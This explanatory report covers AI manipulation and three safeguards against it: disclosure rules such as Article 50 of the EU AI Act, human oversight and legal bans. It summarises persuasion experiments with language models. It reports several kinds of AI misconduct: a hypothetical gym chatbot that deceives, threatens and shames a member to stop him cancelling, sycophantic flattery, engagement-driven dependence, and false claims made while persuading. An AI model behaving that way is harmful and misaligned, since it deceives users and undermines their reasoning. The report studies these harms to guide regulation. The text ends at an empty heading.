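# Safeguards against manipulation by AI: human oversight, disclosure and regulation

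## What counts as manipulation by AI and how strong its influence is

An AI system manipulates people when it influences them by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. Most of the concern is about chatbots that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Hundreds of millions of people come across AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts. Much of this content's influence is harmless, and some of it helps people. Researchers and governments have proposed three main safeguards against manipulation: telling people when AI is involved, having a human who can review or stop what the system does, and banning manipulation by law. How well any of these could work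 depends partly on what counts as manipulation and how strongly AI systems influence people.

### Five forms of influence

Suppose a member called Daniel tells his gym's chatbot that he is thinking of cancelling. To keep him as a member, the chatbot might show him that he came eleven times last month and that eleven single tickets would have cost more than his subscription. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing a person through honest evidence and argument that they can examine and reject. Daniel can check the figures, and he can reply that he will be away all summer.

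If the chatbot tells Daniel that former members pay double to rejoin, and the gym has no such rule, it deceives him by causing a false belief. If it threatens to publish his progress photographs unless he stays, it coerces him. Coercion is usually open, and Daniel understands what is happening, but the threat leaves him no acceptable alternative. A nudge is much milder. For example, the cancellation page could list "pause for three months" first, with the box already ticked, but leave every other option one click away.

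Now suppose Daniel mentioned his divorce earlier in the conversation, and the chatbot answers his request to cancel by asking how he felt the last time he looked in a mirror. This is a clear case of manipulation, even though the question contains no false statement or threat and removes no option. If it works, it does so because shame distracts him from deciding whether the membership is worth the money.

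The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the example suggests. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so they would count the invented rejoining fee as both. They define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They also concede that the theoretical distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach can cite sound evidence about health and shame the client about his body in the same session.

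A different difficulty is deciding when a nudge counts as manipulation. Patients seem more willing to accept an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other, so it is unclear whether choosing the wording that favours the operation is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) records no consensus on which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation.

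### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation, process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Many philosophers regard this as a *pro tanto* wrong, which always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the person ends up worse off.

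Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If shame keeps Daniel at the gym and he becomes fitter and happier, he has suffered process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. Honest persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome, as when someone follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A rule against bad processes would cover Daniel's case, while a rule against bad outcomes would not. But whoever enforces a rule against bad processes would have to define what counts as bypassing a person's reasoning, and there is no agreed definition.

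Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Most people would call a guilt trip or a threat to sulk manipulative, although neither stops the target from thinking. Defining manipulation as influence that does not engage people's reasoning at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, is therefore too narrow. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits slanted rankings and framing effects well, but not nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice. Some philosophers therefore require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. Others define manipulation by trickery or by pressure, or doubt that a single definition exists.

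In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues consider four possible parts of a definition of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with each. Including intent requires a way to measure the intent of software, but leaving it out risks counting a lot of innocent influence as manipulation. Including harm requires judging which influences are bad for people, and people disagree about that because their values differ.

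### The channels

AI influences people by several routes, some more visible than others. The most familiar is published content, meaning posts, articles, images and videos that people come across without talking to an AI. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, included in Bengio and colleagues' review, AI-written propaganda shifted readers' views by about 21 percentage points, close to the 23 points for real covert propaganda.

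Conversation lets the system answer objections as they come up. This kind of persuasion can also do good. In another experiment from the same review, three exchanges with a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

Companies design companion chatbots for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship with the user. These chatbots have tens of millions of users, some of whom have become strongly dependent on them. Dependence may arise unintentionally, as a side effect of optimising a chatbot for engagement. Ordinary chatbots have a related tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with and flatter users whether or not they are right.

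Product recommendations bring a commercial interest into the conversation. Many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or put AI sales agents on their websites. Writing suggestions are probably the least conspicuous channel, and they come closer to hidden influence than anything a chatbot does by arguing openly. When 1,506 people wrote about social media with help from an AI system that offered biased suggestions, their views shifted by 13 points within about five minutes, and fewer than 30% detected the bias.

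### How strong the influence is in experiments

Most of the laboratory evidence concerns political conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling, moral appeals or supplying facts. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

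The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with that control group. Bengio and colleagues give 12 points for this study, which is close to the result for the study's most persuasive single model. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

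Contrary to a common fear, using information about a person's attitudes and background to tailor arguments never added as much as one point to a chatbot's persuasive effect. The most effective strategy was instructing the model to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Supplying facts is a rational way to persuade, but the model's claims were less accurate when it was told to do so. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, against 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the cause of the persuasion, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

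*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports a series of experiments comparing AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results describe AI persuasion without disclosure.

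| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

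Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

These studies measure persuasion in general, so they do not show how much of a shift came from reasons the person weighed and how much came from reasoning that failed. The last finding suggests that the two are hard to separate even in principle. Someone who receives 37 claims in quick succession and cannot tell the false ones from the true has little ability to examine and reject them, even if the conversation looks like rational persuasion because it consists entirely of evidence and argument.

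The final experiment in the series measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### What a ten-point shift means

A ten-point effect means that people who had the conversation ended up, on average, ten points higher on the 0-to-100 scale than people who did not. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 goes from opposing the policy to supporting it, but someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes it. The same average could also come from a few people moving a long way and the rest not moving at all.

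In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns, so the gap reflects the format and the time people spent as well as the persuader's skill.

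Opinions about candidates seem to move less than opinions about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

The size of the effect depends at least as much on when it is measured as on the topic. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2026 attitude experiments after five to ten months, the effect of a single conversation with the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation to the charity. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is unknown, and evidence of large effects outside paid surveys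 remains weak.

### Who has to act

The three safeguards rely on different people. Disclosure relies on the recipient. A message would tell Daniel that he is talking to an AI system, or explain more fully that the gym has set it up to keep him from leaving, and he would have to notice the message and adjust how far he trusts what follows. Human oversight relies on a reviewer, perhaps an employee who reads the chatbot's retention messages before they go out and can block them. Under a legal ban, the company must not build or use a manipulative system, and the state has to find and prove violations.

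Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed research up to December 2025, judge the evidence to be mixed for every proposed safeguard against manipulation. Labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and there is little evidence that better education about AI protects people. Training models to be truthful requires developers to define truth, and it can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. Monitoring for manipulation requires access to a system's output and a working definition of manipulation. Regulators also have trouble defining it, and Bengio and colleagues expect that measures strict enough to limit the harm would probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

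## The case for telling people when AI is involved

A disclosure rule avoids the difficulty of defining manipulation. Whether Daniel is talking to an AI system is a question of fact, and his gym can tell him in one line at the top of the chat window. Since 2018, lawmakers in California, New York, China, India and the European Union have adopted such rules.

### Why supporters want disclosure

The simplest argument is that people have a right to know whom they are dealing with. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a voice that hesitated and said "mm-hmm" like a person. Duplex had not talked the receptionist into anything she would regret, but critics objected that she did not know she was talking to a machine and that Google had given her no say in the matter. Google promised that the system would identify itself. In *The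 Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel C. Dennett compared software that passes for human with counterfeit money and wanted the law to treat its makers as it treats counterfeiters. The European Commission appeals to autonomy and human dignity in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

This argument holds even if disclosure changes nobody's mind. If Daniel learns that he is talking to an AI and keeps his membership anyway, the gym has respected his right to know.

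A second argument does depend on the effect of disclosure. The European Commission expects that people who know they are dealing with AI will avoid relying on it too much and will adjust their trust in what it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people are poor at spotting false claims, so knowing the source of a claim gives them another way to judge it.

Supporters also prefer disclosure because it restricts speech less than a ban does. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court did not let Ohio punish him for the illustration or the legal advice in his advertisements, but it did let the state require him to mention the costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest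 in withholding plain facts. By the same reasoning, a gym that must tell customers they are talking to an AI system can still make all the same arguments to them. However, this lenient test applies to commercial speech, and a rule for political campaigns would probably face a stricter one.

The last argument for disclosure is accountability. A missing notice is much easier to prove than a manipulative purpose, since a screenshot of the conversation may be enough. Marks in AI-generated files can also help people other than the reader check where content came from. The European Commission lists regulators, independent researchers, journalists and online platforms among those who benefit from such checks.

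### Persuasion knowledge

The expectation that people will discount what an AI system tells them is based partly on research into advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over a lifetime what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. People use this knowledge once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and they then interpret what they have heard differently. A shopper may take a compliment on a jacket as kindness until she learns that the shop assistant earns commission. Similarly, the question about the mirror might stop influencing Daniel once he saw it as a technique for keeping members.

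Friestad and Wright did not claim that people always resist a persuasion attempt they recognise. Someone who recognises a sales pitch can still decide that the seller is honest and buy the product. Supporters of disclosure can accept this, because they want people to weigh a message, not necessarily reject it.

To recognise a persuasion attempt, people need some idea of the persuader's motive and usually some spare attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied both in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), using encounters in which a salesperson flattered a customer. People busy with the encounter were less likely than onlookers to suspect the flattery, unless the salesperson's motive was already obvious.

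Daniel learns from the most common kind of notice that he is talking to an AI system, but not what the system is for. He has to work out for himself that the gym has set it up to stop him leaving, while reading and answering its messages. Some people might even trust the system more after learning it is an AI, because they think of machines as neutral, a tendency the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic.

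### Four kinds of notice

An identity disclosure tells people they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission suggests "You are interacting with an AI system" for on-screen notices and "This is an AI-powered assistant" for phone calls.

A content label does the same for an image, a recording or an article, which may reach people long after an AI system made it. The EU offers free labelling icons, including "Fully AI-Generated" and "Partially AI-Modified" versions, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*. The CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognised the basic icon more readily when it appeared with a word such as "modified".

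An intent disclosure states what the system is meant to get the user to think or do, and on whose behalf. Daniel's might read: "Your gym uses this assistant to persuade members not to cancel." This disclosure fits the theory of persuasion knowledge best of the four, because it includes the motive. It would also remove some of the concealment that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider the essence of manipulation. Rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors are a partial precedent.

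A warning label describes a way the system may harm the user. A sycophantic chatbot's label might read, "This chatbot often agrees with people even when they are wrong."

The argument from free speech is strongest for the first two kinds. That a chatbot is an AI system is a plain fact, and few companies could object to stating it. A general-purpose assistant has no single aim to disclose, and a company might dispute that its chatbot flatters people. So Daniel would learn the most about the attempt to influence him from the notices that are hardest to write and to justify imposing on a company.

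### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main disclosure rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page places some duties on providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market, and others on deployers, which use one professionally.

Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must design them so that people learn they are interacting with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The only general exception is for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission would apply the exception only where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for an employee's does not.

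One prominent notice is usually enough, but it is not sufficient to mention AI in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or announce that "Services on this website use AI". The European Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, financial or health advice, and systems that children use. It also wants notices to be proportionate, because people stop noticing banners they see everywhere.

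Some influential systems fall outside this duty. The European Commission excludes recommender systems and text auto-completion because, in its view, they do not interact directly with the user. Biased writing suggestions would therefore probably not require a notice. A reply that an AI system drafted for a customer service employee would probably not require one either, if she reviewed it properly and sent it herself.

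The European Commission's guidelines are more demanding for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The Commission expects agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. This comes close to intent disclosure, although it reveals whom the agent is acting for and not what that party wants. It also goes further than the wording of Article 50, which mentions only that people are interacting with AI. The guidelines are not binding, so a court might not follow them.

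If Daniel's gym built its chatbot in-house, the gym is the provider and has to make sure he is told that he is talking to an AI system. If the gym uses another company's product unchanged, that company has the duty. In either case, the notice would satisfy Article 50 even if it didn't mention that the chatbot's task is to keep him as a member.

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text have a second duty to add machine-readable marks to the output, such as watermarks or signed metadata, so that software can detect where it came from. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. People usually cannot perceive these marks, so the European Commission also expects providers to make sure people who come across the content have access to a tool for detecting them. Computer code, very short outputs and standard editing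 such as spelling correction are exempt.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough. The European Commission interprets "real" broadly, so the person in a video need not exist if someone like that plausibly could. The deployer also need not intend to deceive anyone. An AI-generated product picture that makes the goods look better than they are can count as a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

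The Act still leaves a large gap for private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a purely personal capacity has no duty to label it. A platform that merely carries it has no such duty under the Act either, although a separate EU law lists labelling among the measures that the largest platforms may take against serious risks.

The remaining labelling duty covers AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's examples are an AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's storm warning. A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user is not covered, because nobody has published it. Only the chatbot duty therefore applies to political persuasion in a private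 conversation. Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when AI is used to recognise their emotions or categorise them by their biometric data.

### Enforcement, guidelines and the code of practice

Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The extra time does not apply to the chatbot notice or to the labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's own AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also supplies the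 underlying general-purpose model.

The European Commission published its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after they were translated and formally adopted. The Commission has since posted translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

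Independent experts drafted a separate code of practice, which the European Commission published in June. The code is voluntary and covers marking and labelling, but not the chatbot notice. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law, while others have to demonstrate that their own methods are adequate, the Commission explains. Providers that sign commit to marking methods that include digitally signed metadata, according to *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

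About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission later listed 266, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon, Midjourney and xAI were not on that list, but the legal duties apply to them anyway.

The European Commission stresses that an AI system can give every notice Article 50 requires and still be prohibited under the AI Act. The EU therefore uses disclosure alongside a ban, although some supporters of disclosure defend it as the milder alternative.

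### Rules in other jurisdictions

Other lawmakers have made different choices about who must disclose and when. The table gives each rule as they adopted it.

| Rule | Start date | Who must act | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, SB 1001 | 1 July 2019 | People who use bots in sales or elections | None in the law itself |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users who post | Penalties under other laws |
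| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's companion law, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Private lawsuits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Online intermediaries, including social media platforms | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
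| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers and deployers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

SB 1001 is much narrower than Article 50. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. To win a case, the state has to show that the bot's user intended to deceive, whereas a missing notice can be enough to break the EU rule. A company that let customers assume its chatbot was human might therefore comply in California but not in the EU.

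The two laws on companion chatbots cover long relationships. In New York, the operator must tell every user at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat the message at least every three hours if the interaction continues. SB 243 requires the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, a rare example of a compulsory warning label.

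A three-hour interval makes sense if the worry is dependence, but it does little about persuasion in a single sitting, which may take only minutes. SB 243 also excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so Daniel's gym would have no duties under it.

China and India concentrate on content and involve the platforms that spread it. Under the Chinese measures, AI services must add perceptible labels to content that might confuse or mislead the public, and must also put a label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label and, if they find it, show a notice that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing, they must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be, or as suspected of being AI-generated when they detect traces of AI. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post, so the measures cover the private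 individuals whom Article 50 leaves out.

India's rules make large social media platforms ask users whether a post is AI-generated and use technical means to check the answer. Services that let people create AI-generated content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar identifier. The government's first draft, in October 2025, would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. After objections from industry, the final version dropped the figure but still required the label to be prominent.

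## The case for keeping a human in the loop

A notice leaves Daniel to protect himself. If the gym keeps a human in the loop, an employee who can review or stop what the chatbot does may catch a manipulative message before Daniel sees it. The idea has wide support. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article that criticises how oversight works in practice, describes human control as the premise of every framework for governing AI, from EU law to company policies.

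### What a person adds

Supporters argue that a person brings context and moral judgement. Suppose the employee reads the chatbot's question about the mirror before it is sent. She may know about Daniel's divorce, and she can see that the question is cruel. Unlike message-screening software, she does not need an agreed definition of manipulation to see this.

A person can also be held responsible for the result. Nobody can sue or dismiss a chatbot, but a business can dismiss an employee, and a customer can sue the business. Supporters of human oversight expect people to read a message more carefully when they are responsible for it. Holding them responsible is only reasonable if they have the time to read the message and the authority to reject it, because otherwise they take the blame for a system they could not control.

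Oversight gives the people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. If software refuses a woman a loan because of a debt she has repaid, she can explain the mistake to a loan officer. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the EU rules on such decisions, connects those rules with human dignity, on the grounds that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. Like the argument for a right to know, this one does not depend on the outcome, because the woman gets a hearing even if the loan officer turns her down.

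Finally, a person can stop the system. A chatbot that has started to shame members may be talking to hundreds of them at once. An employee who notices can switch it off the same day, long before a regulator or court could act.

The case for human oversight is strongest when the manipulation is accidental, such as when a chatbot trained to keep customers has learned that shaming them works. If the gym wants its chatbot to shame people, the employee overseeing it is much less useful to Daniel, because she works for the gym.

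A human overseer has to be good at the job. The World Economic Forum article argues that people learn to oversee an AI system through practice, and that they lose this practice when the system takes over the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may no longer notice what a draft has left out. The article still favours oversight, but it recommends that overseers do some of the work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and show that they can override the system.

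### What the reviewer sees and can do

An editor who approves AI-written text sees all of it before any reader does. She can compare it with its sources, rewrite it or reject it. This works for articles and marketing emails but is hardly practical in live conversation. An editor would need about a minute just to read what the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments wrote almost instantly.

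Moderators of live chats typically see only the conversations that software or a user has flagged, and only afterwards. They can read the transcript, restrict an account or report a fault to the developers, but they cannot take back a message that someone has already read. They may never see the subtler cases, because a filter that looks for threats or sexual content would probably not flag something as ordinary as a question about a mirror.

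When the user of a companion chatbot is in crisis, a trained employee could take over the conversation. She would see the recent messages and could reply, or call the emergency services if she knew where the user was. New York's companion law and California's SB 243 do not require this. They require operators to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, so a person becomes involved only if the user contacts that service.

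A doctor or loan officer who uses AI advice to make a decision sees the system's recommendation, and perhaps the evidence behind it, and can follow or ignore it. The patient or borrower may never deal with the system, so the person it might mislead is the professional. That puts the professional in much the same position as an ordinary chatbot user who has nobody else to check its answers.

A supervisor watches the system as a whole without reviewing each output. At Daniel's gym, she might see how many members cancel and how many complain, along with a small sample of conversations, and she can have the chatbot changed or switched off. If cancellations fell by half after an update, she would have to read the conversations to find out whether the chatbot had become more helpful or more manipulative.

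### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

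Employment is one of the high-risk areas, so an example is software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the recruiter who oversees it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults, such as low scores for everyone who has changed careers;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence, or one's own judgement, says it is wrong;
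- interpret the output correctly, so that she knows what a score of 72 means;
- disregard or reverse the output, for example by interviewing someone the software ranked last;
- interrupt the software with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider has to make oversight possible, but Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each result. The recruiter may also know about automation bias and still give in to it. Professional pilots have shown the same bias in flight simulators, according to the World Economic Forum article.

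The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

How much Article 14 helps against manipulation depends on which systems the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also includes systems intended to influence elections or voting, if people are directly exposed to the output. A chatbot built to win votes for a candidate would therefore need human oversight. Daniel's gym chatbot would not, and most companion chatbots probably would not either.

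None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law the EU published nine days earlier, delayed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and official guidance.

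The AI Omnibus also weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. An overseer's competence therefore depends more on what her employer chooses to provide.

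### Article 22 of the GDPR

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a bank let software refuse the woman's loan, that would probably be such a decision.

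Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, which draws on guidance from EU data protection authorities, explains that a human reviewer needs the authority and capability to change an automated decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds. A bank employee who can only read the software's answer back to the applicant does not meet this standard.

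Even a capable human reviewer may not be enough. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argues that the right to contest a decision is more than a right to human intervention, and that it should shape how organisations design their systems. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an old debt but never tells her the reason, she does not know what to dispute, however sympathetic the loan officer is.

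Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*). If it is a prohibition, a bank that leaves refusals to software without a valid exception breaks the law even if no customer complains. If it is a right, the bank may be able to wait until someone objects. The campaign group EDRi (2026) opposed a European Commission proposal, saying it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states dropped the change, but the draft is not final law.

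Article 22 does little about manipulation because it covers decisions that organisations make about people. When the chatbot persuades Daniel to stay, Daniel makes the decision himself. Targeted advertising is a possible exception. The EU data protection authorities thought that targeting an advertisement at someone would not usually affect that person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but could if the advertiser exploited a known vulnerability.

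### The exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so. Fact-checking is the minimum, and correcting spelling or grammar is not enough. Nor is it enough to have an editorial policy, run an automated check or approve a text without engaging with what it says.

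Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission also wants their identity and contact details to be public and easy to find, for example in a website's legal information.

Publishers other than newspapers can also use the exemption. The Commission's examples include a public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out, and a listed company's sustainability report that its compliance staff have reviewed. A self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed does not qualify.

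### One news article, checked in two ways

Suppose a local newspaper uses an AI system to turn the minutes of a council meeting into an article about the closure of a swimming pool. According to the draft, councillors voted unanimously and the closure will save €400,000 a year. In fact they voted nine to six, and the saving is €400,000 over five years.

In one version of events, an editor who knows the council checks the draft against the minutes and corrects both errors. The draft gives only the council's reasons, so she calls a councillor who voted against the closure and adds his objection before approving the article. The publisher is legally responsible for the article and gives its own contact details on the website. The article needs no label, even though an AI system wrote most of it.

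In the other version, the editor runs a spelling check, moves a comma and publishes the article with both errors in it. The publisher is just as responsible as before, but nobody has examined the substance, so the newspaper must label the article as AI-generated. Asking a second AI system to check the facts would not remove that requirement, because the guidelines do not accept automated review.

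If the careful editor has an AI system rewrite the article in a livelier style after approving it, the newspaper loses the exemption and has to label the new version unless someone reviews it again. Strictness about late changes is reasonable because a rewrite can alter the opinions a text expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts from text that people had written, with instructions to preserve its voice and meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. A basic fact-check could miss a shift like this, because an article can be slanted without containing a false statement.

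### Why the label depends on the review

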